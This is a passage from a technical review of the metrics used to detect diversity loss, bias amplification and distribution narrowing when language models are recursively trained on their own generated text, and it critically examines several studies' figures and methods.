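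The Hindi result is weak. None of the temperatures tested showed richness falling while min-entropy rose. The min-entropy crossing depends on an average change of −0.0004 bits, while individual seeds typically differed from that average by 0.64 bits. Removing a punctuation mark that the word splitter had left attached to words reversed the order of the min-entropy and collision-entropy crossings.

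For Chinese, Srivastava counted Chinese characters, but at higher temperatures the model largely stopped writing them. Excluding spaces, they fell from 85% of the output at generation 0 to 2.2% at a temperature of 1.10 and 0.17% at 1.25. Entropy computed from those characters alone would have left out nearly everything the model wrote. Collision entropy fell at every temperature when computed from all characters, but rose at the higher temperatures when computed from the model's own tokens.

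The choice of unit matters less for the English and Hindi texts. Srivastava counted them again in several other ways, including by character, by byte and by another model's tokens. Min-entropy turned before richness in 12 of the 13 distinct measurements, and the full order held in nine.

A separate comparison covered ten combinations of model, language and training method, each with and without truncation at a top-p of 0.8. After nine generations, the truncated runs had lower entropy than the untruncated ones at every order tested and in every seed. Truncation removed 78–92% of word types in nine settings and 59% in the tenth, where the sampler also penalised repeated tokens. In five of the ten untruncated settings, the models lost 10–32% of their types while collision entropy held steady or rose. Most rises were below 0.1 bits, so the large rise in English GPT-2 is not typical.

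A person monitoring a single model has no second run for comparison and must rely on the direction of change, which is less dependable. Srivastava counted the settings in which every truncated seed moved one way and every untruncated seed moved the other, and found only three out of ten for collision entropy and seven for min-entropy.

The size of the change in richness, regardless of direction, was more useful. On average across 14 test settings, it ranked a model that had become much worse at predicting human text above one that had not about 97% of the time. Ranking models by generation number alone achieved 91%, so much of that success may come from later generations usually being worse. All the recursively trained models in the study had fewer than 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on books, mostly fiction.

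### Distinct-n and self-BLEU

Counting single words ignores their order, so it can't detect stock phrases. Distinct-n can, because it counts sequences of n words:

distinct-n = unique sequences of n words / all sequences of n words

Distinct-1 is the type-token ratio, and distinct-2 is the last row of the table for texts A and B. Some studies report repetition as rep-4, which is 1 minus distinct-4.

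Self-BLEU compares different texts with one another. It is built on BLEU, a score that researchers developed to compare machine translations with human ones:

BLEU = b × (m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × m₄)^(1/4)

Here mₙ is the share of a text's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference texts, and b is a penalty for being shorter than the references. Self-BLEU scores each generated text against the others and averages the results. Suppose a model gives two answers, "I love this idea" and "I love this plan", and we count only single words and word pairs. Three of the four words and two of the three pairs match, so self-BLEU is √(3/4 × 2/3), or about 0.71. A model that gives the same answer every time scores 1.

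*Fidelity, Diversity, and Privacy* (2026) uses self-BLEU and the type-token ratio to look for template-like writing in synthetic clinical reports. The two measures detect different faults. A hundred identical reports could each have a varied vocabulary and no repeated phrase, and only self-BLEU, which compares the reports with each other, would reveal the duplication.

In Srivastava's untruncated runs at a temperature of 1, the phrase measures barely changed over nine generations. Distinct-2 rose by 0.024, distinct-3 rose by 0.008, self-BLEU fell by 0.019, and rep-4 didn't change to three decimal places. None of them moved in the same direction in all five seeds. In the same texts, the number of types fell by 43% and collision entropy rose by almost one bit, and both changes were in the same direction in every seed.

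The phrase measures do respond at other temperatures. At 0.9, distinct-2 fell by 0.485 and self-BLEU rose by 0.197. Between temperatures of 0.99 and 1.00, the measures switch from indicating a loss of diversity to indicating a gain, so they are least informative in an experiment at a temperature of 1.

A large loss of vocabulary can leave phrase measures almost unchanged because the remaining words still allow far more pairs than the text can hold. A vocabulary of 4,000 words allows 16 million ordered pairs, and losing 24% of the words still leaves more than 9 million. A text of 13,000 words has room for only 12,999. Text B is an extreme example, with a vocabulary of only four words and no repeated pairs.

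Most of the words that disappear occurred only once or twice. If a later model writes "a bird stood in the reeds" where an earlier one wrote "a heron stood in the reeds", its output loses a word type, but "bird stood" is probably as rare a pair as "heron stood" was.

Function words then move the score in the opposite direction. Pairs such as "of the" are among the most repeated in English, and they become less common when "of" and "the" do. In Srivastava's texts, the min-entropy of word pairs rose by 1.63 bits, which means the most common pair's share fell to about a third of its previous value.

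Longer sequences behaved differently. The min-entropy of three-word sequences fell by 0.83 bits, so the most common one became about 1.8 times as frequent. Later models sometimes got stuck in loops such as "haydn haydn haydn". Such loops can top the frequency list yet take up too little of the text to affect distinct-3, the usual phrase score. Min-entropy therefore revealed a fault that distinct-3 had missed, although both were calculated from the same counts.

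Nonsense can also score well on phrase measures, because random text rarely repeats itself. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) compared ways of generating synthetic text from private data, including DP-SGD, which adds random noise during training to protect privacy. The DP-SGD text had a self-BLEU near zero and very high n-gram diversity, both normally excellent scores. But accuracy on the paper's usefulness test was only about 5%, and the paper attributes the extra diversity to noise.

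### Six ways of generating the training text

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested how the choice of decoder, the procedure that picks each token, affects recursive training. They used GPT-2 and the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2. In each generation, the previous model continued 256-token openings from Wikipedia articles for another 256 tokens, and they trained a fresh copy of the original pre-trained model on these continuations.

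Their n-gram diversity score multiplies distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4 within a document, scaled from 0 to 100. The printed formula subtracts each of these from 1, which would reverse the scale, but the reported scores are clearly higher for more varied text. The table gives the scores for generations 0 and 9, with self-BLEU also scaled from 0 to 100. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens.

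| Decoder | GPT-2 diversity | GPT-2 self-BLEU | SmolLM2 diversity | SmolLM2 self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | 1.0 → 0.7 | 61 → 67 | 7.0 → 3.0 | 62 → 50 |
| Beam search | 16.8 → 10.9 | 62 → 68 | 6.8 → 2.9 | 61 → 44 |
| Pure sampling | 94.9 → 99.8 | 24 → 7 | 90.8 → 91.6 | 38 → 33 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 33 → 55 | 83.0 → 24.4 | 46 → 62 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 39 → 42 | 82.6 → 57.4 | 49 → 61 |
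| Top-p 0.95 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 28 → 27 | 87.4 → 47.4 | 42 → 61 |

Pure sampling, at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, raised n-gram diversity in both models, while the other five decoders lowered it. Even lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 reduced diversity by about 70% in both models, which agrees well with the collapse Srivastava found at the same temperature. The beam search that Shumailov and colleagues used produced very repetitive text from the start, and Drayson and colleagues dropped it from their later experiments as unrealistic.

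Under pure sampling, GPT-2's text became less like human writing as its diversity rose. Its diversity score started above the 88.8 of the human-written continuations and rose further. By generation 9, its score on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text and is 100 for the human text itself, had fallen from 90 to 7. SmolLM2's MAUVE score fell only from 91 to 84 with the same decoder. A diversity score should therefore be compared with the score for human text, and even a match only means that the two texts are equally repetitive.

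The two measures sometimes contradict each other in the table. When SmolLM2 always chose the likeliest token, its n-gram diversity fell, which indicates more repetition, but its self-BLEU also fell, which indicates less. Each document probably repeated a phrase of its own more and more, which would make it more repetitive internally but less similar to the other documents.

Srivastava measured every model with one fixed sampler, but in this experiment each model wrote its text with the decoder that produced the training data. Large differences between rows at generation 0 therefore come from the decoders, and only the change along each row reflects the training.

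### Concentration of the next token

In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) look for narrowing in both the next-token distribution and the generated text. They consider a model collapsed when its next-token distributions are highly concentrated on a few tokens.

They ran ten generations with four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each generation trained on 1,000 documents, each made up of a 64-token human opening and a continuation of up to 64 tokens from the latest model. After each generation, they gave the model 1,000 openings it hadn't trained on and recorded the probabilities of its 100 most likely next tokens.

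They summarised these probabilities in two ways. One is the percentage of openings for which a single token has a probability above 0.99. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σₖ |qᵢ − qₖ| / (2m × Σᵢ qᵢ)

Here q₁ to qₘ are the token probabilities and m is 100. G is 0 if all the tokens are equally likely and 0.99 if one token has all the probability.

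Both measures rose over the ten generations in all four models. In one example, Llama2-7B was given an opening from a research abstract that ended with "In this". It initially gave "paper" the highest probability as the next word but left other words a reasonable chance. By the tenth generation, "paper" had almost all the probability. The models' writing also deteriorated. Given an opening about a Bulgarian church, the later models repeatedly wrote "The church is a".

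The Gini coefficient (G) is not very sensitive when probability is concentrated on a few tokens. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, G is 0.98, and if ten tokens each have 10%, G is 0.90. Going from an even choice between two tokens to complete certainty is a large change, but it raises G by only 0.01. The percentage above 0.99 detects this change, but not a fall from ten options to two.

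Gambetta and colleagues also measured Shannon entropy within each document and divided it by the logarithm of the number of types in that document. With all their datasets combined, this ratio fell by about 7.5% over ten generations of training on model-written text, and didn't fall in models trained on human text. The division removes richness from the measure and leaves only evenness. An endless repetition of "The church is a" would get the maximum score of 1, because it uses its four words equally. The average probably fell anyway because each document also included its human-written opening, so the looped words were much more common than the rest.

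The rise in concentration depends on how the training text is sampled. Gambetta and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, all of which favour likely tokens. In Srivastava's untruncated runs at a temperature of 1, the average entropy of the next-token distribution on human text rose by 0.75 bits, while the number of tokens with a probability above one in a million fell by 46%, from 6,728 to 3,665, so richness and evenness again moved in opposite directions. When Srivastava trained with a top-p of 0.8, the model's uncertainty fell from the equivalent of about 26 equally likely tokens to about 2.4.

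Gambetta and colleagues link concentration to how predictable the training documents are. They sorted 10,000 human-written and 10,000 model-written documents by how predictable the original Llama2-7B found them, divided each set into tenths, and trained a separate copy of the model on each tenth. Less predictable documents led to less concentration in both sets, but model-written documents led to more concentration than human-written ones. They then trained each generation on the 1,000 least predictable documents available. This kept concentration lower than training on randomly chosen human documents did, though nearly all the selected documents were human-written.

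### From single tokens to whole documents

A model can be almost certain of every next token and still write a varied document, because different contexts call for different words. Srivastava gives an exact formula for this. For any one word, the variance of its probability across contexts is the average of its squared probability minus the square of its average probability. Adding this up over all words gives

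S(document) = average S(context) − V

The left side is the chance that two words match when we draw both from the average of all the distributions. The first term on the right is the same chance within a single context, averaged over contexts. V is the total variance of the word probabilities across contexts.

The formula gives a document-level S of 0.25 for both of the models that name a cat, a boat, a café and a band. Model A, whose names depend only on the request, has an average within-context S of 1 and a V of 0.75. Model B, whose names don't depend on the request, has an average within-context S of 0.25 and a V of 0. For collisions, the formula is the counterpart of the earlier Shannon entropy identity with the mutual-information term.

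Srivastava computed the terms for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 200 passages from four books:

| Temperature | Average S within a context | V | S for the document | Document H₂ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.885 | 0.020 | 5.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.568 | 0.017 | 5.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.265 | 0.255 | 0.010 | 6.63 |
| 2.0 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 10.75 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the model puts nearly all the probability on a single next token in most contexts. If every context had the same distribution, the document's collision entropy would be only 0.14 bits. It is 5.65 bits because the most likely token varies so much between passages.

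Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 reduces the average concentration within a context by 0.64 but the document's concentration by only 0.01. The two terms on the right nearly cancel, so a small change in either can determine whether the document's concentration rises or falls. A lower temperature or a smaller top-p always makes a single next-token distribution more concentrated, but it doesn't necessarily do the same to the word counts of a whole text.

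By this formula, V can be close to 1 in ordinary varied text even if the model is certain of every token. If the text is "The church is a" repeated forever, the model is just as certain, but there are only four contexts, so V is 0.75 and two randomly chosen words match a quarter of the time. Measuring next-token probabilities on a fixed set of human passages can't reveal this loss of variety, because those passages supply varied contexts that the model would not produce in its own writing.

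## Diversity of grammar, meaning and viewpoint

Tevet and Berant (2021) distinguished diversity of form (wording and grammar) from diversity of content (what a text means). Measures based on word and phrase counts would rate "Take a walk in the park" and "Stroll through some gardens" as diverse because they share no words, although they give almost the same advice. The same measures would rate "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" as repetitive, even though the sentences contradict each other. Recursive training could reduce either kind of diversity without the other, so each needs its own measures.

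### Distances between meanings

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual measure of semantic diversity is the average pairwise distance, D, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of texts.

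The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate the effective number of dissimilar texts. We put the similarities of n texts into an n × n matrix, divide it by n, and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. Each eigenvalue shows how much of the set lies along one of n independent directions, and together they add up to 1. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi Score is the exponential of Shannon entropy, with the eigenvalues of the texts' normalized similarity matrix in place of word frequencies. For n texts, it is 1 if they all have the same meaning and n if they have nothing in common.

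Suppose a model gives three answers when asked how to spend a free afternoon: walk in the park, stroll through gardens, and bake bread. The two walking answers have a similarity of 0.9, and baking has a similarity of 0 to both. D is (0.1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.70. The similarity matrix has eigenvalues of 1.9, 1 and 0.1. Dividing them by 3 gives 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033, so the Vendi score is 2.16. This fits the intuition that the model has made slightly more than two distinct suggestions.

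Now suppose all three answers differ moderately, with a similarity of 0.3 for every pair. D is still 0.70, but the Vendi score is 2.76. The average distance can't distinguish two near-duplicates and an outlier from three evenly spread answers.

The average distance also barely changes when rare meanings disappear. If different meanings have a similarity of 0, D is essentially 1 − S, where S is the chance that two random answers mean the same thing. If ten common meanings each make up 9.5% of the answers and fifty rare ones each make up 0.1%, losing all fifty rare meanings lowers D only from 0.91 to 0.90. The same loss lowers the Vendi score from 13.2 to 10 and the number of meanings from 60 to 10.

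### Summaries, abstracts and stories

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured the diversity of wording, grammar and meaning in one recursive training experiment. They used OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on three tasks that give the writer increasing freedom: summarising news articles, completing scientific abstracts from a title and first sentence, and writing stories from short prompts. They fine-tuned generation 0 on human examples, then trained five more generations, each from a fresh copy of the base model and only on text from the generation before it.

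For grammar, they introduced a new measure, the counterpart of D for sentence structure. A parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, forming a tree. An algorithm converts each tree into a vector based on its local patterns of links, and the score is the average distance between these vectors.

The table gives the scores for human text, generation 0 and generation 5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Higher scores mean more diversity.

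| Measure | News | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 7.36 / 5.99 / 3.66 | 3.09 / 2.06 / 1.69 | 2.23 / 0.84 / 0.61 |
| Distinct-3 | 81.1 / 68.5 / 49.2 | 75.0 / 48.3 / 29.5 | 70.6 / 44.2 / 38.6 |
| 100 − self-BLEU | 73.3 / 74.6 / 65.3 | 71.0 / 64.2 / 57.5 | 67.0 / 61.6 / 60.3 |
| Syntactic diversity | 3.17 / 1.65 / 0.82 | 4.52 / 3.80 / 4.10 | 4.84 / 4.23 / 1.96 |
| Semantic diversity | 46.6 / 47.2 / 46.6 | 40.4 / 39.4 / 37.1 | 43.7 / 41.4 / 42.5 |

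The results only partly support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that creative tasks suffer the most. Over the recursive generations, stories lost the most only in syntactic diversity, which fell by 54% for stories and 50% for news but rose by 8% for abstracts. Stories lost the least on distinct-3, at 13%, compared with 28% for news and 39% for abstracts. In vocabulary, the type-token ratio fell by 62% for stories and 19% for news between the human text and generation 0, but that step is ordinary fine-tuning on human text.

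The decoding settings make the tasks even harder to compare. The news summaries used a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.1, which is close to always picking the most likely token, while the stories used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. These higher settings may have kept the stories from losing more diversity.

Semantic diversity hardly changed in any task, although Guo and colleagues report that the texts became less coherent. They infer that synthetic training data affects form more than content. However, their semantic diversity score compares outputs across a whole test set, so differences between the prompts can keep it high even if outputs for the same prompt become more alike.

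In the abstracts, one habit clearly grew stronger. Human authors in this field often end an abstract with a link to their code or data, and later generations added several made-up links in a row to a single abstract. Both the act and the phrasing are repeated, but different web addresses could make a phrase count overstate the text's diversity.

In further runs on the story task, Guo and colleagues tried two changes to the training data. Discarding the 20% of synthetic texts that a classifier rated least grammatical worsened the loss of diversity, probably because such filters favour conventional sentences. Adding fresh human stories, which made up about a fifth of the training set, helped only slightly.

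### Constructions gained and lost

A single score for syntactic diversity doesn't show which constructions have become rarer. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, counted 17 features separately over ten rounds of training. The models were GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and three sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each round, the model generated 3,000 texts of 256 tokens from a fixed set of prompts, and Liu then trained it further on those texts. Liu sampled the texts at a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.95, with a penalty on repeated tokens.

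Liu assigned each feature a structural depth, the minimum number of nested grammatical dependencies it requires. A word like "however" has a depth of 0 because a writer can insert it almost anywhere. A passive has a depth of 2, and a subjunctive ("if I were") has a depth of 3. The table shows how each feature's rate per token changed in GPT-2.

| Depth | More frequent | Less frequent |
|---|---|---|
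| 0 | Discourse markers +126%, hedges +44%, em dashes +29% | Exclamation marks −99% |
| 1 | Regular past tense +80%, conjunctions at the start of a sentence +19% | Coordination −14%, quotation marks −15%, semicolons −64%, colons −65% |
| 2 | Adverbial clauses +2% | Relative clauses −28%, irregular past tense −52%, passives −56%, parentheses −57%, question marks −92% |
| 3 | None | Subjunctives −53% |

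Liu concludes that self-training amplifies surface markers while deeper syntax decays. Standard measures of complexity rose at the same time. Parse trees became 45% deeper, words became 25% longer, and the type-token ratio in 100-word windows rose by 10%. Srivastava also found that this ratio rose at a training temperature of 1, even though the vocabulary shrank.

The evidence that surface markers grow is stronger than the evidence that deep syntax decays. On average, features of depth 0 grew by 200% in Pythia-1.4B and 345% in Pythia-2.8B. But in Pythia-2.8B, features of depth 2 fell by only 3% and subjunctives rose by 4%. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks became 44% more common and parentheses 723% more common, while passives halved.

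The correlation between depth and decay is also fragile. In GPT-2 alone, the rank correlation was 0.37, which could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Across all five models, it was 0.54. Three repeat runs of GPT-2 gave only 0.09 to 0.18 after six generations, compared with 0.42 in the main run. In a control run on fresh human text, it was 0.04.

Some of the classifications are debatable too. Liu places irregular past-tense verbs at depth 2 because they cluster in embedded positions in the sample, but "went" needs no more syntax than "walked". Exclamation marks are a surface feature, yet they nearly disappeared. Liu attributes this to their low starting frequency, 1.03 per 1,000 tokens, which left them too rare to be amplified. But hedges grew from a starting frequency that was hardly higher, 1.16 per 1,000.

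The evidence that clause structure becomes shallower is also mixed. The number of embedded clauses per sentence rose by 33%, though perhaps only because sentences became longer. Liu quotes a sentence from the last generation as an example of shallow structure with only one subordinate clause, but it has at least four, introduced by "that", "while", "how" and "so".

Liu presents depth as a better explanation for a feature's decay than frequency, since initial frequency was only weakly related to decay. This is consistent with the resampling theory, because all these features were common enough to survive resampling. Even subjunctives, the rarest listed at about 0.24 per 1,000 tokens, occurred roughly 180 times in each generation's training text. Changes this large in common features suggest a systematic bias in training or decoding.

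The decoding method affects these results. When Liu sampled at a temperature of 1 with no truncation for five generations, features of depths 0 and 1 both fell by about 11% and those of depth 2 fell by 26.5%. The relative order stayed the same, but the surface markers no longer grew. This matters for questions about persona because hedging is a matter of manner. The main run's output became more hedged, but the same model's hedging might not have grown at all under a different sampler.

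### Spectral measures

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, track semantic narrowing with the eigenvalues of an embedding matrix. They place the embeddings of the outputs side by side as the columns of a matrix M and compute the Gram matrix G = MMᵀ. Their measure is its log-determinant:

log det G = Σ log λᵢ

If the embeddings all have length 1, G has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Vendi score's similarity matrix before that matrix is divided by n. But very small eigenvalues have little effect on the Vendi score, while the log-determinant falls without limit as any eigenvalue approaches zero.

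For the similarity matrix of the three afternoon suggestions, the log-determinant is ln(1.9 × 1 × 0.1), or −1.66. If the two walking answers become identical, the eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0. The Vendi score falls only from 2.16 to 1.89, but the log-determinant falls to minus infinity. Gu and colleagues prevent this by adding 0.001 to each eigenvalue, which gives −6.2 here. The log-determinant therefore detects well when a minor direction of meaning has almost vanished, but it can also react strongly to tiny differences.

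They tested the measure on OPT-125M over 50 generations of training on purely synthetic data, starting from 1,000 passages of technical documentation. After each generation, they gave the model the same prompts and embedded its answers as vectors of 384 numbers. They corrected the log-determinant for sample size and reported the change from the base model.

The measure fell by 151 when every generation restarted from the base model, and by 1,537 when each continued from its predecessor's weights. If the drop were spread evenly over 384 directions, each eigenvalue would shrink by about a third with restarts and by about 98% with continued weights. Distinct-2 differed much less between the two loops, ending at 0.33 with restarts and 0.25 with continued weights. Roe and colleagues found that trait scores in their DPO runs similarly depended on continuing the weights, so this choice may affect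 both diversity and persona.

Most of the narrowing with restarts happened early, although the paper describes it as gradual. The measure had fallen by 139 after five generations and then fluctuated without a clear trend. With continued weights, the decline was very uneven, at 1,323 in generation 34, 305 in generation 35 and 1,285 in generation 36. The difference between the two loops is convincing, but their final values are not precise estimates because each setting was run only once.

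Gu and colleagues also calculated a worst-case bound for use when only part of the output is available. With continued weights, this bound rose by 1,921 in generation 19 even though the log-determinant was falling, so an alarm based on it would have missed the narrowing. They suggest that a few dominant directions had grown stronger, but that seems unlikely because each direction contributes only a logarithm to the total, and a few could hardly add so much.

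### Which human texts resist narrowing

All these experiments start from human text, and some kinds of human text may withstand recursive training better than others. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations on Twitter posts, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each generation, they added synthetic and new human texts to a growing pool. To produce the next model, they trained one of four small base models, chosen at random, on a sample from this pool.

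One study measured semantic diversity by average pairwise distance and used a larger language model to judge quality. On its main set of tweets, almost nothing changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. Losses of diversity and quality grew when the synthetic share was an eighth and a quarter, then levelled off from a half upwards.

To find out which properties of the human data mattered, researchers divided four datasets into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each cluster. They then used regression to relate six properties of a cluster to how much diversity and quality its chains lost. Across all the chains, lexically diverse clusters lost more of both, and high-quality clusters lost less. Clusters with longer texts lost more quality. Semantically diverse clusters lost less quality, but semantic diversity had almost no relationship to the loss of diversity across all the data.

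Small models may be less able to imitate varied wording, which would explain the result for lexical diversity. However, the direction of that result is somewhat unclear, because the main text says that lexical diversity "is estimated as SelfBLEU", which falls as diversity rises, and doesn't mention reversing the scale.

Kovač and colleagues also trained models on all three platforms at once. The properties of one platform's data rarely predicted what happened to text generated for another. Only three of the 72 cross-platform relationships were statistically significant, about as many as would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold, compared with 18 of the 36 relationships within a platform. The models received a separate instruction for each platform, which probably helped to keep the styles apart. If this also holds for larger models, diversity could fall sharply in one kind of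 writing without the drop being visible in an overall average.

### Counting claims and viewpoints

Embedding distance and the Vendi score don't measure how many viewpoints a set of texts contains. Two opposing opinions about the same policy are often close together in an embedding space because they share a topic and most of their vocabulary, while two answers that make the same point with different examples may be further apart.

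A more direct method is to count claims. A program, usually a language model, breaks each answer into short statements that could be true or false. It then groups statements that mean the same thing, for instance by checking whether each implies the other. The researcher counts the groups and measures how evenly the claims are spread among them.

Suppose three people ask why a town's shops are closing. One answer is high rents and poor parking, another is expensive leases, and a third is online shopping. These answers make four claims, which fall into three groups because high rents and expensive leases mean the same thing. The groups have shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, so the effective number of claims (the exponential of Shannon entropy) is 2.83. A claim that rents are not the problem would form a new group, even though an embedding model might place it close to the claim about high rents.

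Wright and colleagues use claim counts of this kind to study epistemic diversity, the variety of claims that models make about the world. Their method can detect lost viewpoints, but they compare different models rather than successive generations of the same model, so their results do not provide evidence that recursive training removes viewpoints.

More direct evidence comes from Kovač and colleagues, who trained chains of models on tweets by US senators. They varied the mix of left-wing and right-wing tweets in the human data and had a language model rate the political lean of the output. Over the generations, neutral tweets became more common and far-left and far-right tweets became less common, while the shares of moderately left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same. Few of the tweets stopped being political, so the main change was a decline in extreme positions within the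 same subject.

The change in average lean depended on the human data. If the data leaned strongly to either side, the average lean became less extreme. If the data leaned moderately left, the output moved further left, and if it leaned moderately right, the output ended up on the left. This would happen if every chain drifted towards a common point somewhat left of centre. To predict whether the starting lean would grow, shrink or reverse, one would therefore need to know where the original data stood relative to that point, as well as that extreme viewpoints were lost.

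### Gender bias in generated biographies

Recursive training can also strengthen the association between a group of people and a role. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with professional biographies. They trained the 500-million-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, they had the model generate biographies and trained it on them, continuing from the previous weights.

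The model generated the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography. In few-shot generation, it was given a profession and three human biographies as examples.

After each round, Proskurina and colleagues tested the model on unseen human biographies. For each biography, the model chose between the person's actual profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The researchers compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession, then averaged the squared differences to get an overall gender gap.

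| Round | Gap, seeded | Accuracy, seeded | Gap, few-shot | Accuracy, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 80.1% | 13.2 | 80.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 80.8% | 16.4 | 78.8% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 79.7% | 18.8 | 78.9% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 80.5% | 15.6 | 77.8% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 81.9% | 13.9 | 76.5% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 77.4% | 13.5 | 71.7% |

In both cases, the gap grew in the first round, before accuracy had changed much. With seeded generation, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen only from 42.1% to 42.0%. This supports the paper's main claim that bias can increase before the usual signs of damage appear. However, the original model's gap was only 10.3, so training on human biographies had increased it before any synthetic text was used.

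The later rounds are less consistent. The gap stayed well above its starting level with seeded generation, but with few-shot generation it peaked in the second round and then returned almost to where it began. By then, the model's MMLU score had fallen to 24.6%, about chance level. The gender gap can shrink without the model becoming fairer if the model gets worse at recognising everyone's profession.

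Results on other bias measures were mixed. On a test that compares stereotyped sentences with alternatives, the model preferred the stereotype 57.8% of the time after training on human text. After five rounds, the figure was 55.6% with seeded generation and 58.8% with few-shot generation. On another test, the overall bias score doubled with seeded generation, from 0.51 to 1.02.

Lexical diversity would probably not have given an early warning, because a biography can use many different words and still reinforce the link between nursing and women. Proskurina and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.9 partly because the biographies generated at that setting had nearly as varied a vocabulary as human ones.

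### What semantic measures miss

A good semantic measure ignores differences in form that don't affect meaning, so it can't detect the loss of a dialect. "She don't know nothing about it" and "She doesn't know anything about it" make the same claim. If a model stopped using the first form, the number of claim groups wouldn't change and the average embedding distance would probably change very little, even though the model would no longer write the way some people speak.

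*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) gives an example from earlier work on machine translation. Systems translating the English word "president" into French used the masculine "président" disproportionately often compared with the feminine "présidente". After iterative training, the feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared. This is the French word for a group of women presidents, so its loss affects both grammar and who can be described. However, losing it would reduce the number of word types in a large sample of text by only one.

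Embedding models and parsers may also work less well on minority forms. Guo and colleagues caution that their measures may be less reliable outside English, especially in languages with few resources for building such tools. If an embedding model handles a dialect poorly, it could place two different opinions close together just because both are in that dialect.

Small samples can also miss rare opinions. Kovač and colleagues measured each generation on 250 texts. If a model expresses an opinion in one text in 500, a sample of that size has a 61% chance of missing it. They would need about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of seeing the opinion at least once, and many more to tell whether it was becoming less common.

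A simpler way to measure the loss of a dialect or grammatical form is to choose it in advance and count how often it appears, as Liu did with constructions. The count is more informative when the prompts call for the form. For example, asking a model to translate a sentence about women presidents into French can show that it no longer writes "présidentes". A general sample might not reveal this loss, because the word might never have appeared in one.

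## Perplexity and the choice of reference model

Counts of words, constructions and claims show how a model's writing has changed, but not how well the model still predicts what people write. Perplexity on human text can measure this. Researchers also use perplexity to measure how predictable a model's writing is to a second model. Lower perplexity on human text is an improvement, but lower perplexity on the model's own writing is not necessarily one.

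### From probabilities to perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "the church is old" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their negative logs are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, which average 1.39. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, which is 4. On average, the text was as hard to predict as a series of random picks from four equally likely tokens. If the last token were "Norman", with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity would be about 28, so one rare word can dominate the score of a short text.

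The lowest possible value is 1, which means that the model was certain of every token. There is no upper limit.

Perplexities are only comparable between models that split text into the same tokens. If one model treats a surname as a single token with a probability of 1/100, its perplexity on that name is 100. If another splits the name into two tokens with a probability of 1/10 each, its perplexity is 10, although both models give the name the same probability.

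### Two uses of the same formula

Human-text perplexity keeps the text fixed and changes the model. Every generation scores the same human-written passages, which should not be in its training data. A rise means that the model has become worse at predicting human writing. A fall means that it has become better, perhaps because it has trained on similar text. Averaged over many texts, and measured per token,

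ln(human-text perplexity) = entropy of human text + divergence between human text and the model

The first term is the same for every generation, so any change comes from the second, the divergence. The divergence becomes large when the model gives very little probability to text that people write, but it grows little when the model puts some probability on text that people would never write. Suppose a model is perfect except that it puts 1% of its probability on nonsense at every token. Its perplexity on human text is only 1% higher than a perfect model's, but 63% of its 100-token answers contain some nonsense.

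Reference-model perplexity keeps the model fixed and changes the text. A fixed model, often generation 0, scores what each later generation writes:

ln(reference-model perplexity) = entropy of generated text + divergence between generated text and the reference model

Here both terms can change, and in opposite directions. Suppose generation 0 ends a sentence with one of three words, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Its perplexity on its own choices is 2.83. If a later model always picks the first word, generation 0's perplexity on that model's choices falls to 2. If the later model always picks the second, it rises to 4. Both later models have lost all their variety, but only the first has moved towards generation 0's most probable word.

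Human writing usually scores high, so a low value is not the goal in this second use. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B to score answers to the same questions from different sources. The median perplexity was 1.32 for the model's own answers, 2.60 for answers from other models of similar size, and 7.04 for answers written by people. If a later generation's text scored 7, it could be as varied as human writing or partly nonsense, and we couldn't tell which from the score alone.

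### The Wikipedia experiment

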